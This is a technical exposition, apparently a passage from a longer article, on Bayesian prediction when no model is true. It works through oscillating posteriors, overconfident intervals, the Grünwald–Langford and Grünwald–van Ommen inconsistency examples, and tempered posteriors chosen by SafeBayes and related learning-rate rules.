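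Other ties do affect the forecasts. Suppose a person says "yes" half the time, and two models give "yes" probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Both have a divergence of 0.51 nats. Each answer moves the log-odds by 2.2, towards the second model if it is "yes" and towards the first if it is "no", so the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift. Starting from even odds, two more "yes" answers than "no" answers give odds of 81 to 1 for the second model, and four more give odds of over 6,500 to 1. After 100 answers, there is a 76% chance that one of the models has more than 99.98% of the weight.

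Such a walk returns to zero infinitely often, so whenever the posterior comes close to certainty in one model, it eventually swings to the other. These reversals become rarer over time. The chance that the models are never tied between the 1,000th and the 2,000th answer is about one half, and the same is true between the millionth and the two-millionth. Over an ordinary stretch of answers, the posterior would probably look settled. The forecast is nearly always close to 0.1 or 0.9, with a KL error of about 0.51 nats, whereas a predictor that kept equal weights would have no error.

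Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges in any sense to a fixed distribution over the closest models. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider normal distributions whose means must be at most −1 or at least 1. When the true mean is 0, the models with means −1 and 1 are equally close. They extend their theorem to finitely many closest models, but it shows only that the posterior concentrates near those models, not how the weight divides among them. Mildner describes the limiting behavior as a significant open problem when there are three or more closest models and the prior gives no single model positive weight.

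Kleijn and van der Vaart call their example somewhat artificial, and exact ties are probably rare. Near ties are less rare, and they look like exact ties for a long time. If the person's true rate is 0.51, the 0.9 model is closer, but the drift in its favor is only 0.044 per answer, compared with random steps of 2.2. The accumulated drift takes about 2,500 answers to exceed the typical random swing.

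In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss problems that can arise without a true model. They consider an agent that is part of the world it tries to predict, so it is smaller than that world and cannot store an exact model of it. They point out that the regret bound still holds, but anything beyond it can fail: the posterior may oscillate forever, the probabilities may be miscalibrated, estimates of averages and of hidden variables may be bad, and the agent may get causes wrong.

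The 0.4 and 0.7 models show the calibration problem, since the predictor settles on 40% for something that happens 50% of the time. A predicted average can also be far off even when the divergence is tiny. Suppose one purchase in 1,000 costs a million dollars and the rest cost one dollar. A model that gives the large purchase a probability of one in a million has a divergence of 0.006 nats, but it predicts an average purchase of about \$2, when the true average is about \$1,001.

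The web version of the discussion, *Embedded World-Models* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the same point to mathematics. No computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a rich mathematical theory. A reasoner that starts with computable probabilities and updates on each newly proved statement therefore has no correct hypothesis to converge to, and its beliefs can swing wildly as more statements are proved.

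### How sure the posterior is

After 100 typical answers, the posterior probability of the 0.4 model is 0.999. This figure assumes that one of the two models is true. If neither is, it measures only how far one false model is ahead of the other. As the weight concentrates on one model, the disagreement among the models that still have weight disappears. A predictor that used this disagreement to measure its uncertainty would report almost no uncertainty, even though its forecast was off by ten percentage points.

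Adjustable parameters bring a second kind of overconfidence. Suppose someone picks tea or coffee at random each Monday and sticks with it until Friday. The class models each workday's drink as an independent toss of a coin with an unknown bias $\theta$, the probability of tea. The closest coin has the correct long-run share, 0.5. After 100 weeks, the posterior is calculated as if the 500 drinks were independent choices, so its standard deviation is about 0.022. But the person made only 100 choices, so the observed share of tea has a standard deviation of 0.05. A 95% interval from the posterior therefore contains the true long-run share only about 63% of the time.

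Jewson reviews the general result, which includes a 2012 theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart. Under regularity conditions, the posterior for a false model approaches a normal distribution around the closest setting $\theta^*$, just as it would around the true setting of a correct model. Its width no longer matches the variation of the best-fitting setting from one sample to another. With a single adjustable number, the two variances are approximately

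$$\text{posterior: } \frac{1}{nH}, \qquad \text{sampling: } \frac{J}{nH^2},$$

where $H$ is the expected curvature of the log loss at $\theta^*$ and $J$ is the variance of its slope there. With several numbers, $H$ and $J$ are matrices, and the second expression becomes $H^{-1}JH^{-1}/n$. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because $J$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$. If the model is correct, $J = H$ and the two variances agree. For the tea drinker, with each week as one observation, $H$ is 20 and $J$ is 100, so the posterior variance is five times too small.

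The posterior can also be wider than necessary. If the person strictly alternated between tea and coffee, the share of tea would hardly vary.

Correcting the width would accurately represent the uncertainty about where the closest setting lies, but it would not show how far that setting is from the truth. The coin with a bias of exactly 0.5 still gives tea even odds on Tuesday, although Monday's order has already determined Tuesday's. It loses 2.8 nats per week compared with the true probabilities, however many weeks of data there are.

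### Approximating the truth without containing it

Some misspecified classes leave no permanent error. Suppose a person says "yes" exactly one third of the time, and the class contains every coin whose bias has finitely many decimal places. No coin in the class has a bias of one third, but 0.3, 0.33, 0.333 and so on come as close as one likes, and each extra digit cuts the divergence by a factor of about 100. The class has no closest model, because the divergence can always be brought nearer to zero but never reaches it.

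The posterior in this case never settles on a model, but the forecasts converge to the truth. Suppose each extra digit divides a coin's prior weight by 20. In expectation, 0.33 overtakes 0.3 after about 1,200 answers, and 0.333 overtakes 0.33 after about 120,000. Over a million answers, the mixture's expected total KL error is at most 9.2 nats. If only one decimal place were allowed, the posterior would settle on 0.3 and the expected total error would be about 2,600 nats. The larger class's total error still grows without limit, unlike in the realizable case, but its error per answer goes to zero.

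Mildner's theorems allow for classes like this one, where no model attains the lowest rate. Basak, Roy and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits*, study a more practical case. A regression tree divides the possible circumstances into regions and makes one prediction for each, and their model averages over many trees. They assume only that the true curve is continuous over a bounded range of circumstances, and don't require any model in the class to match it. They prove that the lowest KL rate is zero and that the posterior converges to the truth, with an error that shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as much data, compared with four times for a correct model with a few adjustable numbers.

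Basak and colleagues describe this as consistency under fundamental misspecification. This is fair in that no model in the class is true, but the proof requires the lowest rate to be zero, so it doesn't cover a class that stays at a fixed distance from the truth. Their simulations suggest that a flexible class can still produce accurate estimates of uncertainty. With normally distributed errors, their intervals contained the right value 94% of the time, while the coverage of two standard tree methods fell as low as 82% and 80%.

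A class of models with a fixed limit on memory and running time will usually stay at some distance from the truth about a person's behavior. A class that can keep growing without that limit may approximate the person, if the person's habits are stable enough for the approximation to be meaningful. Even then, there may be no useful bound on how long this takes, because, as Mildner notes, long-run averages of a stable process can converge arbitrarily slowly.

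The two kinds of class can be hard to tell apart over short periods. The class with models of every finite memory length can approximate the runner's behavior, while the class limited to ten days of memory cannot. But over the first hundred days, even an exact model's expected total log loss would be only about half a nat lower than that of the best ten-day model.

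## When the posterior does not settle on the closest model

When a class is too rich for Kleijn and van der Vaart's convergence theorem, bad models that have fitted the data so far by luck can keep the posterior away from the closest model forever. The regret bound still holds, so the mixture's log loss stays low even though nearly all the weight is on models that predict badly on their own.

### An endless supply of lucky models

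In 2004, Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, proved that this can happen in a countable class, even if the closest model starts with most of the prior weight. They studied classification, which means guessing a label such as "yes" or "no" from known features of a case. (The proof also covers MDL, or minimum description length, a related method that picks the model giving the shortest encoding of the data.)

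Their construction carries over to a person who answers a long series of yes-or-no questions. For each question, the predictor is given an infinite list of cues, each pointing to "yes" or "no". One of them, the good cue, matches the person's answer 80% of the time. On 40% of the questions, the easy ones, all the other cues match the answer. On the remaining 60%, the hard ones, each of the other cues independently has a 50% chance of matching. Each of these cues is therefore wrong 30% of the time overall, compared with 20% for the good cue.

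Each model in the class relies on one cue and assumes that cue is wrong at the same rate for every question. The closest model uses the good cue with an error rate of 0.2 and loses 0.50 nats per answer. The best model for any other cue loses 0.61. None of the models is exactly right, because each ignores the information in the other cues. For example, if all the other cues agree, the question is almost certainly easy.

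About 600 of the first 1,000 questions are hard. The chance that a particular bad cue matches every answer is $2^{-600}$, but the list of cues is endless, so some do, and the first of them typically appears around position $2^{600}$. Grünwald and Langford use heavy-tailed priors, in which the $k$-th model has a weight of roughly $1/k$. The lucky cue's small prior weight therefore gives it a penalty of about $\ln 2^{600}$, or 416 nats, but it has made no errors. The good cue may have half of the prior weight, but its 200 or so errors give it a log loss of about 500 nats. The posterior therefore favors the lucky cue by about 84 nats, or a factor of $e^{84}$. Smaller corrections reduce this lead, but they grow only logarithmically with the number of answers, while the lead grows in proportion to it.

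On the next hard question, a lucky cue is right only half the time. When it fails, others further down the list have still been right every time, so the weight keeps moving from one set of lucky cues to another and never returns to the good cue. A predictor that guesses the more probable answer under the mixture is wrong about 30% of the time, however much data it has.

Several features of this example matter:

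- **No model is true.** If the good cue's model were exactly right, its posterior weight would go to one, because any true model with positive prior weight in a countable class eventually wins.
- **The bad models never run out.** A finite list eventually contains no cue lucky enough. With a million bad cues and equal prior weights, the luckiest one typically stays ahead of the good cue for about 300 answers.
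- **The prior has a heavy tail.** If the weights fall like $1/k^2$, the lucky cue's prior costs 832 nats and the good cue wins. The proof still works for some other error rates, such as 1% for the good cue and 2% for the rest. It doesn't work if the weights halve at each position.
- **Some questions are harder than others.** The models assume a constant error rate, but the bad cues are perfect on easy questions and useless on hard ones.

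With a good cue that is wrong 20% of the time, the construction allows a permanent error rate of up to 36%. The relative increase can be larger when the cue is more accurate. If the cue is wrong 1% of the time, the mixture can be wrong 4% of the time. The mixture's error rate also has an upper limit, because each wrong guess adds at least $\ln 2$ nats to its loss and the regret bound limits its total loss. If the best error rate is 1%, the mixture's long-run average can't exceed about 8%.

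The data contain enough information to find the good cue. Grünwald and Langford show that a simple rule succeeds by choosing the cue with the lowest sum of observed error rate and a penalty. The penalty is larger for cues with less prior weight and shrinks as data accumulate. They concede that statisticians don't often turn yes-or-no rules into probabilities in the way their proof requires. For decision trees, the usual method gives each branch its own error rate, which avoids this misspecification but makes the class much larger.

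### A regression with exact and noisy points

No computer could handle a list of $2^{600}$ cues, so the proof leaves open whether ordinary models have the same problem. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) tested this with linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. A linear model predicts a number as a weighted sum of predictors, plus normally distributed noise with constant variance. The class contained models with up to 50 predictors. The prior favored small models but had a heavy tail, and a uniform prior gave indistinguishable results.

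In the simplest version, a fair coin decides how to generate each data point. On heads, the input is a random number between −1 and 1, and the output is pure noise around zero. On tails, the input and the output are both exactly zero. A person who leaves home at exactly 8:00 on office days and at varying times on other days would produce somewhat similar data. The predictors are polynomials in the input, up to degree 50. The closest model is the simplest one, which has no predictors and correctly gives an average output of zero everywhere. Its only error is its constant noise variance, which is half the true variance at the noisy points and too large at the exact ones.

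The posterior nevertheless moved to more and more complex models as data came in. After 100 points, about 50 of them exactly on the correct curve, its average curve followed the noise and was far from zero at many inputs. Those exact points caused the problem. The data contained no outliers, which are a well-known problem for models with normal noise.

The main experiment used independent, normally distributed predictors instead of polynomials. The true average output was 0.1 times the sum of the first four predictors. Half of the points had noise with a variance of 1/20, and the other half had all predictors and the output set to zero. The closest model had the four correct predictors and a variance of 1/40. In a control experiment, every point followed the same linear rule with a noise variance of 1/40, so the class contained the true model. Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over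 30 runs of each experiment.

In the control, ordinary Bayesian updating had a low squared error, found the right number of predictors, and estimated its own error accurately. Allowing up to 100 predictors instead of 50 made almost no difference.

With half of the points exact, it did badly on all three measures. In a longer first version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report that its squared error was about three times that of the closest model until the sample reached about 100 points. The method then recovered slowly, and much later when the class allowed 100 predictors. The exact points carry little information about the coefficients, so a good method should need about twice as many points as it does in the control. SafeBayes, a method that chooses a learning rate below 1 from the data, needed about that many.

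Could some detail of the setup explain the failure? Grünwald and van Ommen tried many variations:

- A single model with all 50 predictors, instead of an average over models of different sizes, failed in a similar way.
- When the exact points had a small amount of noise, the problem was smaller but still present.
- Most other priors didn't help. One standard choice worked well when half of the points were exact, but failed dramatically when the share was somewhat higher.
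- Fixing the noise variance well above the closest model's value did help.
- Cross-validation and two common criteria for choosing a model, AIC and BIC, also had severe problems.

In the regression experiment, the posterior eventually recovers with a finite number of predictors, so the experiment doesn't prove that it can stay wrong forever. But recovery takes longer with 100 predictors than with 50, so Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many the posterior would never recover. They show in the supplementary material of the 2017 paper that one of the weakest known conditions for convergence fails in that case, which is consistent with their suspicion but does not prove it.

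### How bad models make a good average

Under Bayes' rule, a model that predicts worse than the mixture tends to lose weight, and this applies to the closest model too. Over $n$ choices, its posterior weight is

$$w_{\nu^*}(x_{1:n}) = w_{\nu^*}\,\frac{\nu^*(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})} = w_{\nu^*}\, e^{-K_n},$$

where $K_n$ is the closest model's total log loss minus the mixture's. After 1,000 answers in the example with the cues, the mixture has typically lost about 430 nats and the good cue about 505. The lead $K_n$ is about 75 nats, so the good cue's weight is around $10^{-33}$.

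Grünwald and van Ommen call such a lead hypercompression, because a forecaster with a low log loss can encode the data in few bits. If the data came from a model drawn from the prior, the mixture would lead that model by $K$ nats or more with probability at most $e^{-K}$. In one run of the regression experiment, the lead passed 30 nats after about 90 data points. With a correct model and prior, the chance of this would be less than one in ten trillion.

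The mixture is an average, so its total loss cannot be lower than that of the model that turns out best in hindsight. The lucky cues have made no errors on past answers. But the mixture does beat the closest model, which is the one with the lowest expected loss on new answers.

An average of bad models can also predict new answers better, because the disagreement among many cues shows whether a question is hard, and no single cue does. On an easy question, all the lucky cues agree, so the mixture gives the right answer a probability close to one. On a hard question, they split about evenly, so the mixture gives each answer a probability of about one half and loses 0.69 nats. Since 60% of the questions are hard, the mixture's average loss is about 0.42 nats, against 0.50 for the good cue.

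Something similar happens in the regression. When all the predictors are zero, the models make nearly the same prediction whatever their coefficients. The mixture's forecast there is narrow, which greatly reduces its log loss on the exact points. At other inputs the models disagree, so the forecast is wider. The mixture's noise level therefore varies with the input, although every model in it assumes constant noise. In the polynomial version after 50 points, the gain at the exact points was larger than the loss from the wrong curve elsewhere.

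### Harmless and harmful misspecification

Probability distributions can be pictured as points in space, with KL divergence as a rough measure of distance. The class is a set of points, and the averages of its members lie between them. A convex class already contains all these averages. If the class isn't convex, the truth may lie near an average that the class doesn't contain, and that average can be closer to the truth than any single model is, even if the models it combines are distant.

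Misspecification is harmful if some weighted average of the models is closer to the truth than the closest single model, and harmless otherwise. Grünwald and van Ommen call these cases "bad" and "benign" misspecification. With the two models that give "yes" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, misspecification is harmful if the person says "yes" half the time, because a weighted average of the two is then exactly right. If the person says "yes" 30% of the time, it is harmless, because mixing in the 0.7 model only makes the forecast worse.

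Harmful misspecification doesn't always prevent convergence. With only these two models, the posterior still settles on 0.4, because there are no new lucky models to replace those that fall behind. But it is a necessary condition, at least for independent choices and a prior with enough weight near the closest model. The reason is again the regret bound. In expectation it becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Bigl(\mathbf{E}\bigl[D(\mu\,\|\,\xi_t)\bigr] - D(\mu\,\|\,\nu^*)\Bigr) \le \ln\frac{1}{w_{\nu^*}},$$

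where $\xi_t$ is the mixture's forecast at step $t$. If the misspecification is harmless, no term can be negative, so the mixture's expected excess loss has to be small at most steps. If it is harmful, negative terms are possible, and the bound can hold while the weight stays on distant models.

The model class in linear regression is not convex. It consists of distributions, and the average of two normal distributions with different means can have two peaks, even though the average of two straight lines is a straight line. A convex version would have to include every mixture of normal distributions around every line, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

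Grünwald and Langford point out that even in a convex class, the average closest to the truth in KL divergence can make more classification errors than the best single rule. In the cue example, the average of the lucky cues has a lower log loss than the good cue but is wrong 30% of the time, compared with 20% for the good cue.

### When low log loss is enough

If the goal was to minimize log loss, arguably nothing has gone wrong. The mixture did better than the best model in the class, and Grünwald and van Ommen agree that ordinary Bayesian updating is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss. This argument applies to forecasts of a person's next choice when the forecaster uses the probabilities themselves, for example to set betting odds or to estimate how likely someone is to answer a message, but not when the forecaster only counts wrong guesses.

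The argument also fails when someone draws a single model from the posterior and acts on it. In the example with the cues, a model drawn after 1,000 answers has typically made only one or two errors, so it assigns its cue an error rate near zero. On new answers the cue is wrong 30% of the time, and the model loses about 1.9 nats per answer, more than four times the mixture's loss and well above the 0.69 nats from giving "yes" and "no" even odds. Grünwald and van Ommen saw the same pattern in their regression, where until about 100 points a randomly drawn model had a very poor log loss while the mixture's was very good. An imitator that picks one model of the demonstrator and follows it through a whole task would have this problem.

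Estimates of a person's average behavior can be wrong too. For a single linear model with noise variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\text{expected log loss} = \frac{\text{expected squared error}}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2),$$

so the closest model also has the lowest squared error. This relation doesn't hold for an average of models. The mixture in the regression had a lower log loss than the closest model because it was narrow in the right places, while its estimate of the average output was much worse. Someone who used such a mixture to find out how a person's sleep depends on working hours could get a badly wrong curve from a predictor with an excellent log loss.

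Error bars are a third case. Grünwald and van Ommen compared the posterior's actual squared error with the error it predicted, and found the posterior overconfident when the class was wrong. A posterior that settles on the closest model can also be overconfident, as with the tea drinker. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, note that the true coverage of its intervals can be arbitrarily far below the stated level. In the regression experiment, the posterior's center is also wrong, and according to the supplementary material, correcting the width with the sandwich covariance would not move the center.

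### How often this happens

There is little evidence from real data. Grünwald and van Ommen call their own setup "evilly chosen", and in 2014 they wrote that the question needed further study. In 2017 they cited a preliminary report by Rianne de Heide, who found the same kind of overfitting in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle's airport and in air pollution measurements from London. The noise level in both data sets appears to vary, and SafeBayes predicted substantially better than ordinary Bayesian updating. They also cite other work in which similar methods did well in practice, but those methods may have done well for reasons unrelated to hypercompression.

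None of this evidence concerns human choices. The same conditions seem plausible there, since people are almost perfectly predictable in some situations and hard to predict in others, and many simple models ignore the difference. A predictor that compares thousands of models on a few hundred choices may also have too little data to rule out models that fit well by chance. It is unknown how often the mixture then gains enough from averaging to keep its weight on bad models.

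A modeler can check for this problem without knowing the closest model by comparing the mixture's log loss on new choices with the average log loss of models drawn from the posterior. If the data come from a model in the class, the gap between the two should shrink quickly. Grünwald and van Ommen prove that, under some conditions, the gap's expected value under the prior falls about as fast as $(\ln n)/n$. In the example with the cues, the gap is still about 1.5 nats per answer after 1,000 answers.

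## Tempered posteriors and the SafeBayes algorithm

Lucky models keep their weight because Bayes' rule gives them full credit for fitting past choices, even when the fit is an accident. One repair is to give every choice less credit. A tempered posterior raises each model's probability for the data to a power η, the learning rate, before combining it with the prior:

$$w^{(\eta)}_\nu(x_{1:n}) = \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:n})^\eta}{\sum_{\nu'} w_{\nu'}\,\nu'(x_{1:n})^\eta}.$$

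With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the weights stay at their prior values. With η = 0.5, each choice moves the log-odds half as far, so 200 choices count for as much as 100 would under Bayes' rule. The power changes the weights but not the models' own forecasts, and the overall forecast is still a weighted average of those. Statisticians also call the result a fractional posterior, a power posterior or an α-posterior.

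### Two models at two learning rates

Grünwald and van Ommen discuss a class of two models, one that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and one that gives it 0.8. Suppose the person says "yes" 65% of the time. The 0.8 model is closer, with a divergence of 0.06 nats, compared with 0.48 for the 0.2 model. Under Bayes' rule, each "yes" multiplies the 0.8 model's odds against the 0.2 model by 4, and each "no" divides them by 4. With η = 0.4, the factor is $4^{0.4}$, or about 1.74, instead of 4.

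After 20 answers, 13 of them "yes", the odds for the 0.8 model are 4,096 to 1 at η = 1 and 28 to 1 at η = 0.4, which give forecasts for "yes" of 0.800 and 0.779. After 100 answers, 65 of them "yes", the odds are about $10^{18}$ to 1 and 17 million to 1, and both forecasts have reached the same wrong value of 0.80, the tempered one more slowly.

With equal prior weights, the same model is ahead at every learning rate, because multiplying the log-odds by η can't change their sign. The learning rate matters more when the prior and the data favor different models. In the example with the endless list of cues, a lucky cue's 500-nat advantage in log loss after 1,000 answers outweighed its prior penalty of 416 nats under Bayes' rule. With η = 0.4, the 500 nats count for only 200, while the penalty is still 416. The combined weight of all the bad cues, including those that have made some errors,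 is then about 30 nats below the good cue's, and the gap grows with every answer.

### Rewriting a false class as a correct one

Why should a small learning rate help in general? Wu and Martin describe an argument from Grünwald and van Ommen's work that turns a misspecified class into one that contains the truth. For independent choices, replace each model ν by

$$\nu^{(\eta)}(x) = \mu(x)\left(\frac{\nu(x)}{\nu^*(x)}\right)^{\eta},$$

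where $\mu$ is the person's true distribution and $\nu^*$ is the closest model. For $\nu^*$ the ratio is 1, so its rewritten version is $\mu$ itself. Nobody can compute these new models, since $\mu$ is unknown, but nobody needs to. If we apply the ordinary Bayes' rule to them, the factors $\mu(x)$ and $\nu^*(x)^\eta$ are the same for every model and cancel. What remains is exactly the tempered posterior for the original class.

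However, the probabilities in each new model must not add up to more than 1. For the person who says "yes" 65% of the time, the rewritten 0.2 model at η = 1 gives 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.16 to "yes" and 0.35 × 4 = 1.40 to "no", which add up to 1.56. At η = 0.4 it gives 0.37 and 0.61, which add up to 0.98. We can assign the missing 0.02 to a third answer that never occurs. The rewritten class is then valid and contains the truth.

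That sum is also the expected factor by which one answer multiplies the rival's odds against the closest model. At η = 1 the expected odds grow by 56% per answer, again because of a few unusual runs, and at η = 0.4 they shrink. If the sum is at most 1 for every rival, the rivals' combined expected odds never exceed their combined prior odds, even with infinitely many rivals. The lucky cues violate this property under Bayes' rule.

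The upper limit on η depends on the person. With these two models it is 0.45 for someone who says "yes" 65% of the time, 0.29 for 60% and 0.14 for 55%. For someone who says "yes" at least 80% of the time, the misspecification is harmless and η = 1 satisfies the condition. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, any η below 1 is small enough under weak conditions when the model class contains the true distribution or is convex. Otherwise the limit depends on the true distribution, so the predictor has to estimate a suitable η from the data.

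### How SafeBayes picks a learning rate

SafeBayes, which Grünwald introduced in 2012, tries a number of learning rates on the data already collected:

1. Choose a grid of values. In their main regression experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen used 25 of them, starting at 1 and dividing by the cube root of 2 each time, down to $2^{-8}$, or about 0.004.
2. For each η, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier observations only.
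3. Compute every model's log loss on the observation that actually came next, and average these losses with the tempered weights.
4. Add up the averages over the whole sequence and keep the η with the smallest total. If several values tie, keep the largest.

In symbols, SafeBayes minimizes

$$S(\eta) = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_\nu w^{(\eta)}_\nu(x_{<t})\,\bigl(-\ln \nu(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr).$$

Step 3 averages the models' losses, whereas the usual way to score a Bayesian predictor is to average the forecasts and take the log loss of the result. In the two-model example, equal weights on the 0.2 and 0.8 models give an averaged forecast of 0.5, which loses 0.69 nats per answer. The 0.8 model, which is the closest, loses 0.71 on average, so equal weights are slightly better under the usual score than putting all the weight on that model. Under the SafeBayes score, equal weights lose 0.92 nats, the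 average of the two models' own losses, so putting all the weight on the 0.8 model is much better.

The same holds for any class, because the expected average loss is the average of the models' expected losses, and none of those is lower than the closest model's. A tempered posterior can therefore score well only by putting most of its weight on models that predict well on their own. The usual score also rewards hypercompression, in which averaging the predictions of bad models produces a good prediction.

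SafeBayes also adds up the scores over the whole sequence, which matters because a check at a single moment would usually miss the difference between the two ways of scoring. With two equally close models, for example, they agree at most moments and disagree only around the times when the leading model changes. Grünwald and van Ommen expect the accumulated difference to grow like the square root of the number of observations, far faster than it should if the class were correct.

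### What a smaller learning rate costs

If smaller values are safer, why not always use a tiny one? The answer comes from a third kind of loss, the mix loss:

$$m_t = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_\nu w^{(\eta)}_\nu(x_{<t})\,\nu(x_t\mid x_{<t})^\eta.$$

The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the tempered posterior after step $t$ divided by the denominator before it. When we add up the mix losses, everything cancels except the last denominator, and the argument behind the ordinary regret bound gives

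$$\sum_{t=1}^n m_t = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:n})^\eta \;\le\; -\ln\nu(x_{1:n}) + \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{w_\nu}\quad\text{for every model } \nu.$$

For η up to 1, the tempered forecast's log loss is never above the mix loss, so it satisfies the same bound on any sequence. Tempering therefore keeps the regret guarantee but weakens it. For a model with a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, the bound on regret rises from 13.9 nats at η = 1 to 34.7 at η = 0.4 and about 1,400 at η = 0.01.

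The SafeBayes score is the total mix loss plus what Grünwald and van Ommen call the mixability gap. The gap is large when the models that still have weight make different predictions about the next outcome. As the learning rate η rises, the mix loss falls because the predictor learns faster. The gap tends to be small up to some critical value of η and large beyond it. SafeBayes chooses the η that minimizes the score.

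Grünwald proved in 2012 that SafeBayes works under two main conditions. The prior must put enough weight near the closest model, and the probabilities that any two models give an observation must differ by at most a fixed factor. For choices from a short list, setting a minimum for every probability satisfies the second condition, but normal distributions violate it. The theorem applies to the average of all the posteriors computed so far, not to the latest one. Grünwald and van Ommen call using the average awkward and suspect that only the proof needs it. In their experiments, SafeBayes did about as well with the latest posterior as with the average.

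### Why Bayes' rule is a poor judge of η

A Bayesian might prefer to treat η as another unknown and estimate it from the data, usually by picking the value under which the predictor gave the observed data the highest probability. This minimizes the total log loss of the averaged forecasts, a score that rewards hypercompression. In the regression experiment, this method selected values close to 1 and did not improve the predictions.

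Grünwald and van Ommen also tested this idea in ridge regression, a method that shrinks a model's coefficients towards zero. With their priors, 1/η plays the same role as the standard penalty on large coefficients, which statisticians often choose by a Bayesian method. This method failed badly when half of the points were exact. Cross-validation, which tests each setting on data left out of the fit, also failed with log loss but worked well with squared error.

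Putting a prior on η does not solve the problem either. For choices from a finite list, $\nu(x)^\eta$ is at most 1 and reaches 1 at η = 0, so treating it as the likelihood would favor η = 0, where nothing is learned from the data. Rescaling it to add up to 1 produces a different set of models, and Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, point out that this procedure has no justification. They instead update a prior on η with data that the models were not fitted to. Their method has two versions, because the best η for predicting new observations can differ from the best η for finding the closest model.

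### SafeBayes in the regression experiments

In the main regression experiment, where half of the points lay exactly on the correct line, SafeBayes chose a learning rate near 0.4 in most runs of 100 points. The mixability gap rose sharply at a learning rate of about 0.5. SafeBayes found the right number of predictors quickly. Raising the maximum number of predictors from 50 to 100 hardly changed its results, but changed those of ordinary updating more.

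When the class contained the true model, SafeBayes was slightly worse than Bayes' rule, except in ridge regression with all 50 predictors, where it had lower error. Grünwald and van Ommen traced this exception to the prior, whose typical coefficients were much larger than the true ones. When they drew the true coefficients from the prior instead, Bayes' rule did at least as well as SafeBayes on average. SafeBayes then usually chose a learning rate of 1/2 or 1/4, which increased its error only slightly.

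They tested four versions of SafeBayes. One depended too heavily on an assumed noise level and sometimes did worse than Bayes' rule. The other three worked reasonably well in every test. Two of these three score the single model whose parameters are the posterior averages, instead of averaging over models. This tended to reduce the squared error, but the version that also estimated the noise level underestimated its own accuracy.

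These tests used data designed to make Bayes' rule fail, so they show that SafeBayes can fix the problem but not how often a fix is needed. Wu and Martin's later comparison is less favorable to SafeBayes, partly because it instead measures whether 95% intervals contain the right value 95% of the time.

### Rules with other aims

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other rules:

- **Information matching** (Holmes and Walker, 2017) sets η so that the expected change from prior to posterior is as large as it would be for ordinary updating with a correct model.
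- **Bootstrap matching** (Lyddon, Holmes and Walker, 2019) sets η so that the posterior's spread in large samples matches that of estimates from randomly reweighted copies of the data.
- **Coverage calibration** (Syring and Martin, 2019) draws new data sets from the observed one with replacement and computes a 95% region for each. It then adjusts η until about 95% of the regions contain the original best-fitting value.

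In one test, the models assumed constant noise, but the true noise was up to 100 times larger at some points than at others. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated data sets in the most severe case.

| Rule | η, 100 points | Coverage, 100 points | η, 400 points | Coverage, 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Information matching | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
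| Bootstrap matching | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |
| Coverage calibration | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |

Coverage calibration, the only rule that aims at coverage directly, came closest to the target. It is slow because it recomputes the posterior for many data sets and learning rates. The rules differed much less when the noise was heavy-tailed but equally strong everywhere. In every case the error of the central estimate was nearly the same under all four rules, so the choice of η mainly affected the width of the intervals.

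Tempering can correct the width of the posterior. The tea drinker chooses once per five-day week, but the model assumes a new choice every day, so the posterior variance is five times too small. Setting η = 0.2 corrects this, because tempering divides the variance by η. In effect, the predictor then counts each week as one choice. In general, the right value of η is $H/J$, where $H$ is the curvature of the log loss and $J$ is the variance of its slope.

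With several parameters, a single η usually can't correct the width of every interval, as Jewson notes. Suppose the ordinary posterior variance is right for one parameter and five times too small for another. The correct η is then 1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. If both have the same curvature, bootstrap matching gives 0.6. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) instead chooses the η that brings the slopes of the posterior's log density closest to those of the correct normal distribution. Its simplest formula divides the sum of the curvatures by the sum of the slope variances, which gives 0.33 in this example. Onizuka proves that this η is never larger than the one from bootstrap matching, so the intervals are at least as wide in large samples. With η = 0.33, the second parameter's interval is still too narrow, though less so than with bootstrap matching,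 and the first parameter's interval is wider than it needs to be.

Coarsened posteriors (Miller and Dunson, 2018) condition on the event that data generated by the model fall near the observed data, rather than match them exactly, because a slightly wrong model should not have to explain every detail. With one standard choice of distance, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with η = α/(α + n), where a larger α means more trust in the models. With α = 100, η is 0.5 after 100 choices and about 0.01 after 10,000. Since ηn never exceeds 100, the posterior never becomes more certain than an ordinary posterior after 100 choices.

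Zafar and Nicholls (2024) suggested choosing η with a posterior predictive check, which simulates data from the fitted model and tests whether the real data look unusual beside them. Their rule takes the smallest η that passes. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that this cannot work for linear models with normal noise and the usual uninformative priors. If the noise level is known, the result of the check is the same for every η. If it is unknown, the result depends on η, the number of points and the number of predictors, but not on the data, which cancel out because the check compares the model's errors with a noise level estimated from those same errors.

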